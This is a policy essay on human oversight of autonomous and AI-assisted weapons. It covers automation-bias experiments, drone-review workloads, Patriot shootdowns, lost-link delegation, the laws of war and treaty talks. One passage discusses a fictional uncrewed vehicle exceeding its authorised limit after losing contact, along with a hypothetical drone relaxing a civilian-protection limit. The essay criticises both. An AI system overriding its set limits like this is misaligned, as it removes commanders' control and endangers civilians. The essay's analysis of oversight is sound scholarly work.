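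In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age. On the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9 percent.

These percentages seem to include trials in which the AI was right, where nobody could have made this mistake. Trials with wrong advice are a better basis for judging a supervisor. Using only those trials and adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed the wrong advice about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent.

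Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this probably overstates aversion to the AI. Only about half of the trials had correct advice, so 45 percent of all trials would mean that people rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. More likely, the count includes people whose first answer already agreed with the AI and who had nothing to change. They acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

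The cadets did use information about the adviser sensibly. They switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described it as thoroughly tested as when they described it as still in testing, while the public made almost no distinction. Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task. In untimed practice they got 77 percent of the aircraft right, while the public got 52 percent, little better than chance. The cadets' advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but the study can't show what caused it. The public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets.

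A crew under fire might do worse than these cadets for several reasons. The cadets committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas a drone operator usually sees the software's box and label first. They also had a clear guide to compare with the picture, they weren't tired, and the test lasted about 12 minutes instead of a whole shift. The test also couldn't measure failures to act when a machine raises no alarm, as happens when a detector misses people in the dark.

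Better software may also make its supervisors less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of these errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose software is wrong in 10 percent of cases and its reviewer catches half of the mistakes, so mistakes get through in 5 percent of cases. If an update halves the software's errors but the reviewer, now more trusting, catches only one in ten, mistakes get through in 4.5 percent of cases, almost as many as before.

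### The cost of interrupting

Supervision also takes time, and in some simulations the delay has led to defeat. In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, simulated battles between units of a few hundred soldiers equipped with swarms of AI-controlled drones and ground robots. People could review photos and video of a target before the robots fired. They interrupted so often that their units lost to units with less human involvement, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Human Interruption Slows Down Military Robots in Simulations*. One expert said "we're going to lose" if the AI is slowed to human speed.

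The finding is plausible, since the side that shoots first often wins. But Breaking Defense attributed it to anonymous speakers at an Army conference, and Smithsonian magazine repeated it from there. The speakers gave no win rates, number of runs or interruption lengths, so it is unclear whether a delay of two seconds was too long or whether it took 30 seconds to make a difference.

A simulation of this kind may also leave out the situations in which people are most useful. Virtual robots receive only the false signals and decoys that a programmer included, and a scenario without civilians can't show whether supervision spares them. If the score depends only on which side wins, a check that correctly approves a target appears only to waste time, and preventing a strike on a bus adds nothing to the score. To measure the benefits of supervision as well as its drawbacks, researchers would need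 to run the same battles with degraded data and count wrong strikes along with losses.

Testing different kinds of interruption would also help. The people in these simulations may have interrupted too much because the system was new to them. With practice, or with authority to step in only for certain targets, they might have kept most of the benefit and lost less time.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who opposes autonomous weapons, saw the research as a step towards justifying them. He expected militaries to drop partial human oversight almost at once under the pressure of war. He suggested allowing full autonomy in a few large-scale systems and banning it in weapons aimed at people.

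### Twelve thousand objects a week

The Avengers platform, which can find up to 12,000 objects a week for Ukrainian analysts to check, shows how the time for each check can shrink. Whether they can keep up depends on how long a proper check takes. If an analyst can do 30 hours of careful checking a week, Ukraine would need these numbers:

| Time per object | Hours of checking a week | Analysts needed |
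|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 33 | 2 |
| 1 minute | 200 | 7 |
| 5 minutes | 1,000 | 34 |

An army at war can supply even 34 analysts, so the weekly total alone doesn't make meaningful human review impossible. But targets don't arrive evenly. With 34 analysts working 30 hours a week each, about six are on duty at any moment. If a tenth of the week's objects arrive during one hour of a Russian attack, each analyst has 200 to check and can spend only 18 seconds on each instead of five minutes. Analysts are therefore most tempted to rubber-stamp when the battlefield is most confusing.

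An army could schedule more analysts for expected attacks, or review the extra objects later. A parked howitzer may still be there in ten minutes, though a moving one may not.

Octopus, Ukraine's interceptor drone, leaves less time for human supervision. If 40 attack drones arrive within two minutes and a person needs 10 seconds to approve each interception, one person could approve 12 and four people could approve all 40. But if an interceptor has only five seconds to catch its target, a 10-second check is too slow however many people are on duty. According to The Cipher Brief, such a system may need to fire within fractions of a second.

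Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts that defending against large numbers of ballistic missiles requires a high level of automation. He warns that operators who trust the system too little and try to control every shot could be overwhelmed. People can still decide when to switch such a system on, which airspace to keep clear and when to shut it down. After 2003, those decisions look more important than approving each shot. An interceptor system that mistakes one friendly aircraft in 20,500 for an attacker may be acceptable in closed airspace during a raid, but not when it runs all day beside a busy air base.

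Taking all authority to fire away from the crew is also risky. After the second Patriot shootdown, the US Air Force forbade the batteries to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Permission would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. Luckily, Iraq launched no more missiles that the batteries needed to stop.

### Spending judgement where it matters

Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a limited resource. A person can make only so many sound decisions in a given period, and fatigue, stress and overload use up that capacity. A routine choice uses less of it for a veteran than for a novice. Wood and Rebera point out that a nap is sometimes the right military decision, because a person whose capacity is running low has to rest or hand over some decisions.

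They use this idea to decide when a commander should rely on AI whose workings nobody can fully inspect. By default, the commander shouldn't rely on it. They imagine a commander who is coping with an enemy build-up but expects to lose control if another front opens. If subordinates are equally busy and simpler software can't help, the commander should consider giving the AI some tasks, such as sorting surveillance video or launching interceptors at incoming missiles and drones, to save human judgement for decisions that need it more.

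Analysts could catch more dangerous mistakes by concentrating on alerts near homes. Suppose an analyst has an hour to check 120 alerts, 20 of which are near homes, and five of those 20 are mistakes. Suppose also that a 30-second check catches 20 percent of mistakes and a three-minute check catches 70 percent. An analyst who spends 30 seconds on every alert would catch one of the five mistakes near homes. An analyst who spends the whole hour on the 20 alerts near homes would catch three or four.

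The other 100 alerts then get no check, so the army has to hold them back or accept the software's answer. The sorting also has to be reliable. If the software sends people only its low-confidence cases, they will never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence. Sorting by a map of inhabited buildings is safer because it doesn't depend on the software recognising objects correctly, though a false position could still cause alerts to be sorted wrongly.

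Another difficulty with the argument is that commanders have to assess their own judgement while it is running out, and exhausted people often don't notice how much worse their decisions have become. Wood and Rebera recommend honesty, self-reflection and the courage to admit limits, and accept that institutional rules can serve as a check. For tired crews, a fixed limit on shift length seems more dependable than self-knowledge. Wood and Rebera also don't measure how quickly judgement runs out, so the idea is a sensible guide to setting priorities, but an army can't use it to work out how many alerts are too many.

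### Do the remedies work?

The Cipher Brief's proposal to cap urgent alerts protects analysts' time, but the alerts above the cap still have to be handled. In the busy hour with 1,200 objects, six analysts who each take five minutes per object can check 72. Removing duplicates would help, because five drones filming the same tank may produce five alerts. The remaining alerts about possible targets for attack should wait, although some of those targets will escape. Alerts about incoming drones can't wait, so capping them would require either firing automatically or deciding to let some drones through.

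Reasons and confidence scores are useful if they help a person check the software's work. The cadets' response to information about testing suggests that trained people can use such signals. But a poorly calibrated score is misleading, and Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely. The most effective designs made people verify the answer independently. For example, an analyst could say what an unlabelled picture shows before seeing the software's answer. This takes longer, so it suits a command post better than the last few seconds of an FPV flight.

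Audits of approval rates can expose the worst rubber-stamping, but they are easy to satisfy. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. A careful analyst catches 40 of the mistakes and wrongly rejects 19 good targets, which gives an approval rate of 94 percent. A bored analyst who rejects 59 targets at random has the same approval rate but catches about three mistakes. A better audit would insert known mistakes into the queue and count how many the analyst catches, with a safeguard to stop anyone from acting on the inserted targets. It would also help show when a high approval rate is justified, since an analyst who approves 99 percent of proposals may be doing a good job if the software is right 99 percent of the time.

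Patriot has the longest record of training people for machine failure. After 2003 the Army added situations like the two shootdowns to its courses and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But by 2017 it had not lengthened the training much, and Hawley reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. His team had also tried a more demanding course, with expert instructors and repeated practice, on members of a working Patriot unit. The results were good, but according to Armed Forces Journal, the Army bought more of the equipment and largely ignored the new way of teaching. It also moved people to other jobs before they had the several years they needed to become expert.

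So there is stronger evidence that armies neglect this kind of training than that the training fails. That evidence is also a warning for Ukraine, where soldiers learn a drone's autonomous modes in a day or less. That may be enough time to learn how to switch on a target lock, but it is hardly enough to learn when to distrust it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, argued in 2026 that people supervising under pressure end up simply approving the system's decisions, and proposed that the law guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. It bases that minimum on studies, including one of drivers in automated cars, in which people understood little of a situation in under about three seconds and gained little after seven. Its paper states that the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds in the Tornado shootdown, but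 the British inquiry's figure was about a minute. If the inquiry is right, the crew had about 12 times the proposed minimum and still fired, because they had no better information and had been trained to trust the system.

The group accepts that time alone isn't enough, but a minimum time would at least rule out checks too short for anyone to perform. The rule would exempt urgent defensive systems, and commanders could waive it when a mission requires. A drone that has lost its link would need such a waiver, because no answer could reach it whether the minimum was five seconds or five minutes. The commander would have to grant it before the drone left.

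## Decisions made before the link is lost

In advance delegation, a commander decides before the mission what a drone may do, and its software works within those limits while it is out of contact. How much human judgement remains after the link is lost depends on how well people can describe, before launch, when they would want a strike and when they wouldn't.

### What a permission contains

A full permission specifies where and for how long the drone may act, what kinds of object it may attack, what actions it may take and what conditions require it to stop. A commander might allow a drone to attack one armoured vehicle on a marked stretch of road before 14:30, but order it to hold fire if its camera detects anyone on foot within 50 metres.

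Some of these limits depend more on the machine than others do. A time limit needs only a working clock, preferably the drone's own, because satellite signals also carry the time and a spoofer can falsify it. An area limit works only if the drone knows where it is. Suppose the area is a square 1 kilometre across and the drone's estimate of its position may be off by 200 metres. To be sure of staying inside, the drone must keep 200 metres from every edge, which leaves a square 600 metres across, or 36 percent of the area. An error of 500 metres would leave no usable area.

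Limits on which kinds of object a drone may attack, and bans on firing near people, are only as reliable as the software that recognises those objects and detects people. Limits on actions are most dependable when the hardware enforces them. If a warhead can't arm without a signal from a person, no software error on the drone can set it off by mistake.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, credit an earlier paper by Devitt with comparing the limits a commander sets before the link is lost to advance care directives, in which patients record the treatments they would accept if they could no longer speak for themselves. The comparison is useful because both are written for a time when nobody can ask their author. But a commander's wrong guess, unlike a patient's, mostly harms other people.

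### Return, wait, continue or abort

Crews also have to choose what the machine does at the moment contact fails. It has four basic options:

| Behaviour | What it may save | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The machine and its warhead | Getting lost, or leading the enemy to the crew |
| Wait | The mission, if the link comes back | Running out of power, or becoming an easy target |
| Continue | The mission, even if the link stays down | Acting on a decision that is out of date |
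| Abort | People near the target | Losing the machine, and leaving explosives where it falls |

Many small drones can't return after losing their link. Jajcay's FPV drones had no compass or satellite receiver, so they couldn't find their way home without a pilot. Even a drone that can navigate needs enough power to get back. If its battery lasts 24 minutes and it loses contact 14 minutes out, it has 10 minutes left for a 14-minute flight.

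An instruction to "continue" after the link is lost can mean very different things. The drone may hold its course until it leaves the interference, as VGI-9 allows, without making any decision about a target. It may finish an attack on a vehicle the pilot has already locked on to. Or it may keep searching and attack something no person has seen. A crew could sensibly allow the first two and forbid the third.

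The best response to a lost link also changes during the flight, so a single rule for the whole mission will be wrong for part of it. A drone that loses its link soon after launch can wait or come back. Over the search area, it could be allowed to film but not to attack. When it is three seconds from a locked target, breaking off may be more dangerous than carrying on, because the drone could crash into a neighbouring house.

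### The vehicle that took the longer road

Hepworth and colleagues would give machines goals as well as limits. Much of the debate about autonomous weapons has been about "meaningful human control", which they describe as a person overseeing the system and being able to intervene. They argue that this needs a link, which the enemy can jam. They instead propose "meaningful human command", which builds on mission command. In this practice, which has roots in the Prussian army, commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them work out how.

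In one fictional example, a soldier is badly wounded and needs surgery, but enemy air defences rule out a helicopter. The commander puts the soldier on an uncrewed ground vehicle, which proposes three routes. The fastest crosses open ground, and the safest is steep and slow. The commander picks the third, a partly hidden track between the two. The vehicle must put concealment before speed. If leaving the planned route would add more than 5 percent to the journey time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

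The vehicle raises more dust than expected. It slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2 to 3 percent to the journey and is within its authority. Then it finds a fallen tree across the track. The detour would add 7 percent, so it messages the commander, but the message fails because the vehicle is in a communications dead zone. The vehicle takes the detour anyway. Partway through, the commander learns of the detour and approves it.

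Most people would probably want the vehicle to do this, and a good human driver would have done the same. On a one-hour journey, the 5 percent limit is 3 minutes and the detour takes 4 minutes 12 seconds, so the vehicle exceeded its limit by 72 seconds to save someone's life. Waiting at the tree would also have exceeded the limit.

But the approval came too late to affect what the vehicle did. Even if the commander had known of a minefield beside the detour, the vehicle would already have been on its way there. Hepworth and colleagues describe this behaviour as a failsafe mode with a higher level of autonomy, but engineers usually use "fail-safe" to mean that when something breaks, the system goes into a state in which it can do less harm.

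The same reasoning is much more worrying in a weapon. Suppose a commander orders a drone to destroy a rocket launcher but not to strike within 200 metres of a house. The link fails, and the launcher is 180 metres from a house. The commander's intent is as clear as in the evacuation, and the drone would break its limit by only 20 metres. But if a drone can relax its limits when it loses contact, an enemy can remove protections for civilians by jamming the link.

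A human subordinate would usually know that the two limits have different purposes. The 5 percent limit was meant to help the wounded soldier, so it makes sense to relax it for the soldier's sake. The 200-metre limit protects people who have no part in the mission, so mission success does not justify relaxing it. An army could write this distinction into its orders by marking which limits the machine may adjust and which it must keep even if the mission fails. That would preserve much of the appeal of mission command without requiring the machine to infer the difference from the commander's intent.

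Hepworth and colleagues accept that part of the analogy fails, since a machine can't share the mutual trust that mission command relies on. They are otherwise more optimistic than Bunker, who in 2020 answered "yes and no" to whether shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative could apply to machines. They change all four answers to "yes", but specify that understanding means functional confidence and that initiative has to stay within bounds. Their main support is the evacuation story, in which the vehicle understands its orders because they wrote it that way. The story clearly illustrates what they want to build, but it isn't evidence that anyone has built it.

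AI models have become much better at interpreting loosely worded instructions, so a vehicle like this is more plausible than it was in 2020. In the story, it also repeats its orders back to the commander before leaving, which is a good way to catch misunderstandings while there is still a link. A large ground vehicle may have room for the computer needed to do this, but a $500 drone probably doesn't, so for now its orders will have to be simpler.

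### A map in Sweden

A Swedish test in January 2026 shows what simple orders can look like. A small drone flew over a test range, detected several objects, rated an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. The drone was an ALMA from the arms company BAE Systems, running software from the Swedish firm Scaleout. The headline of *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) described drones that need no human input or outside communications. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) also reported that the software had relied on a map drawn by people.

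According to 24 Канал, people also defined the mission, set its parameters and pressed the button to start. A pilot stood by and the link stayed up throughout, but nobody used it to intervene, so this was a test with a human on the loop. It is evidence that the software could find, rank and attack a target without help, but it didn't test what the drone would do after losing contact.

On a test range, whoever drew the map had already made nearly all the judgements about civilians. The organisers could keep people out, so anything inside the lines was safe to hit. If every object there was a military vehicle or a dummy of one, even a drone that picked at random would have chosen a permissible target. The software still had to find the objects and recognise the most valuable one, but it relied on a ranking made by people, who had decided that an engineering vehicle was worth more than the alternatives.

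The same map would contain much less human judgement in a war. Lines around a stretch of front that civilians left months ago might leave the software almost as little to decide as they did in Sweden. But with lines around a village with a tank in it, the software would still have to tell the tank from tractors, ambulances and people, which is the hardest part. A human drew the map in both cases, so a buyer should ask what besides the target was inside the lines.

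### What the rules require

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't require a person to approve every shot, so judgement exercised before launch can count. It also doesn't specify how much judgement is appropriate. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, compares similar wording from Britain, which requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO, which requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Such wording can cover different weapons and situations, but it also makes it difficult to show that an army has broken the rule.

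The original 2012 version of the directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if communications failed, the weapon would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. The 2023 version still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. An FPV drone with a locked target fits this definition, but a drone that loses its link and starts looking for another vehicle to attack would count as an autonomous weapon, which generally needs approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

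This could change, because the White House memorandum that ordered an update of the directive also requires yearly reviews, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The first update was due by 3 September, but no new version seems to have been publicly reported, so the 2023 text is the latest known. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also lists January 2023 as the most recent update. Congress may make part of the directive harder to change. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would write the requirement for human judgement into law, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

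The law of war imposes more specific duties. The main treaty on protecting civilians from attack is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the treaty. The United States has signed but not ratified it, though the US accepts some of the same rules as customary law.

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and refrain from attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. If it later becomes apparent that the target isn't military, or that the harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

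Under Article 50, attackers must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects normally used by civilians, such as houses and schools, when it is unclear whether they are being used for military action. Neither article gives a probability. When Britain ratified the treaty, it stated that it understood the rule on persons to apply only when substantial doubt remained after an assessment of the available information. A programmer has to set a numerical threshold for doubt or have the drone refer every doubtful case to a person, which is impossible without a link.

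The duty to cancel an attack is the hardest to reconcile with a lost link, because no reason to cancel can become apparent if nobody is watching. But Article 57 also covers the choice of weapon, so an army doesn't escape its obligations simply by using weapons that it can't see through or recall. If a drone on a fibre-optic cable could have done the same job, and its pilot could have turned it away, a commander would need a good reason to send one that nobody could stop.

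A treaty on autonomous weapons might settle some of these questions, but it won't come soon. In November 2026 the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of the year, and Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed launching them. Diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

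The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) says Russia blocked formal negotiations, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a mandate to opposition from both Russia and the United States. Hepworth and colleagues note that the UN expert group had already moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That wording could cover decisions made before launch, but countries would still have to agree on when those decisions are enough.

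### Forty minutes later

An invented example shows how a lawful permission can go wrong. At 14:00 a reconnaissance drone films six army trucks in the yard of an abandoned farm, with no civilians in sight. A commander authorises an attack by a drone 60 kilometres away, which will take 40 minutes to arrive. At 14:10 the drone loses its link. At 14:25 two families fleeing shelling take shelter in the barn beside the trucks. At 14:40 the drone arrives, having navigated perfectly, recognises an army truck and strikes it, and the explosion brings down the barn.

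The permission was sound at 14:00, because the commander had checked the target and had no reason to expect the families. A commander who knew about them at 14:40 would probably have had to cancel. The drone made no error of navigation or recognition, so better software for those tasks wouldn't have helped. Some limits would have stopped the strike:

| Limit in the permission | Would it have stopped the strike? |
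|---|---|
| Attack only inside the farm | No, the families were inside it too |
| Attack only army trucks | No, the target was an army truck |
| Attack within 60 minutes of launch | No, the drone arrived after 40 |
| Attack within 20 minutes of the last picture of the farm | Yes, the permission would have expired at 14:20 |
| Attack only trucks more than 100 metres from any building | Yes, but these trucks would never have been a permitted target |
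| Film but don't attack without a link | Yes |
| Hold fire if the camera detects people | Only if someone was outside the barn |

The time limit should run from the last observation of the target, not from launch. If the picture of the farm had been 25 minutes old at launch, it would have been 65 minutes old at the strike, after the same 40-minute flight.

How long is too long depends on how often people come to such places. Suppose they arrive at random, on average once every four hours. The chance that someone has come within *t* hours of the last look is

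1 − e^(−*t*/4).

The chance that someone has arrived is 8 percent after 20 minutes, 15 percent after 40 and 22 percent after an hour. A commander willing to accept a 5 percent chance would have to set a limit of about 12 minutes. Where people come only once every two days, the limit would be nearly two and a half hours.

A 12-minute limit would restrict the drone, flying at 90 kilometres an hour, to targets within 18 kilometres, where a fibre-optic cable might have let a pilot keep control anyway. For more distant targets near places where people take shelter, the commander would need to check the area again shortly before the strike.

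One option is to make permission to strike lapse unless somebody renews it. The drone might have to receive a short confirmation at a point on the route where planners expect a working link. Jamming that blocked the confirmation would stop the strike, whereas under an order to strike unless cancelled, jamming would block the cancellation and the strike would go ahead. Requiring confirmation protects the families better, but it also lets the enemy protect the trucks with a jammer, which is Swope's objection again. A commander could reasonably require confirmation for the farm and use the "strike unless cancelled" order for a tank on an empty front-line road.

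A camera-based stopping condition is a useful addition because it can react to something that happened after the last look. If a detector finds 90 percent of the people who come to a place, it reduces the 15 percent risk after 40 minutes to 1.5 percent. If it finds only 8 percent of them at dusk, the risk is still 14 percent, whereas a time limit would work equally well in the dark.

### Testing, records and responsibility

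To show that these limits work, testers need to make the radio link unreliable as well as switch it off. Real jamming often leaves a link that comes and goes, so commands can arrive late or in the wrong order. A drone might receive "resume" but miss the "hold fire" that followed it. Testers also need to combine a bad link with other problems that may accompany it, such as false positions, decoys and poor light.

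Testing the loss of the link at four points in the flight, with three kinds of interference, four kinds of weather and three navigation faults, involves 144 combinations. Three hundred test attacks would cover each about twice. Even if none of them ended in a wrong strike, the true rate of wrong strikes could be as high as 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To show that the rate was below one in 1,000, the army would need about 3,000 attacks without a wrong strike. Simulations can supply many of these cheaply, but they include only the kinds of interference that their designers thought to include.

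Testers also have to count unacceptable collateral damage. If they scored only whether the drone hit a permitted object, they would record the strike on the farm as a success. The 2012 directive's definition of an "unintended engagement", quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, is a better standard because it includes both such damage and strikes on the wrong target.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the US Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. A standard document for each system would list the tests it had passed, its known failures and its suitable uses. This would give a commander some basis for setting limits. It would also help to certify drones before an army has bought thousands of them and come to depend on them.

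Good records make it possible to find out which decision went wrong. Before launch, the army can store on the ground the exact permission, who gave it, which pictures it was based on, and how old they were. The drone can report its position and status until the link fails. Later events are harder to reconstruct because a strike drone usually destroys its memory. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could read data from a drone's wreckage because it was unencrypted. An army will want to encrypt such data to keep it from the enemy, but then outside investigators can't read it without the army's cooperation.

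Records matter because responsibility is likely to be spread over many people. The White House memorandum keeps commanders at every level personally accountable, according to Small Wars Journal. Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the 2023 directive also requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. Hepworth and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons create no accountability gap, because a chain of people always decides to deploy them. They would base accountability on the whole military unit, with its existing rules and doctrine.

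People made the decisions, but it can still be difficult to find one who did anything wrong. If a commander gave a drone an hour to attack a farm where refugees often sheltered, the commander was careless. If the permission expired after 20 minutes and the drone attacked anyway, the developers or testers have more to explain. If everyone followed reasonable rules and families arrived without warning, perhaps nobody is to blame. Additional Protocol I treats attacks on civilians as grave breaches only when someone commits them wilfully, so carelessness may not be enough to convict anyone. However, Article 91 of the Protocol makes the state responsible for the acts of its armed forces, and it may have to pay compensation for violations even if no individual goes to prison.

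### Changes that nobody foresaw

The main objection to delegating decisions in advance comes from Goldfarb and Lindsay, who doubt that anyone can foresee enough. Soldiers may surrender, a ceasefire may begin, or an enemy headquarters may become a field hospital. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the case for removing people from the immediate loop is strongest when communications are lost, but that the danger is also greatest then, because nobody can recall the weapon.

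The objection that nobody can foresee every change is strongest against permissions that list everything that should stop an attack. A list can include surrender and hospitals, but it will always omit something, and the software has to recognise whatever is on it. Time limits are less vulnerable because they don't depend on knowing what will change. If a permission expires after 12 minutes, the system is no longer allowed to attack, whether a ceasefire has begun, a bus of evacuees has arrived or something nobody imagined has happened. The limit can't help with changes in the first 12 minutes, and it makes many long missions impossible.

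Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that armies already use weapons they can't call back, such as artillery shells. Lundgren and Wood point out that anti-radiation missiles and landmines have fitted the usual definition of an autonomous weapon for decades. Israel's Harpy, a drone in service since the 1990s, can search for radar transmitters and attack them by itself. If these weapons are acceptable, being unable to foresee everything isn't a sufficient reason to forbid new ones.

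This is a good reply to the demand that a person be able to stop every weapon until impact, but it is less persuasive as a defence of a drone that hunts trucks. At the same rate of one arrival every four hours, the chance that someone arrives during a shell's 40-second flight is about 0.3 percent, compared with 15 percent for the 40-minute flight and 53 percent for a drone that searches for three hours after the last human look. Harpy can search for much longer than a shell flies, but it looks for military radar signals, which a family in a barn doesn't emit. Trucks are common in civilian life, and people often stand next to them.

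Landmines are the closest precedent for a weapon left active for a long time with nobody able to check its targets. Most countries have banned antipersonnel mines, largely because they go on killing civilians long after the soldiers who laid them have left.
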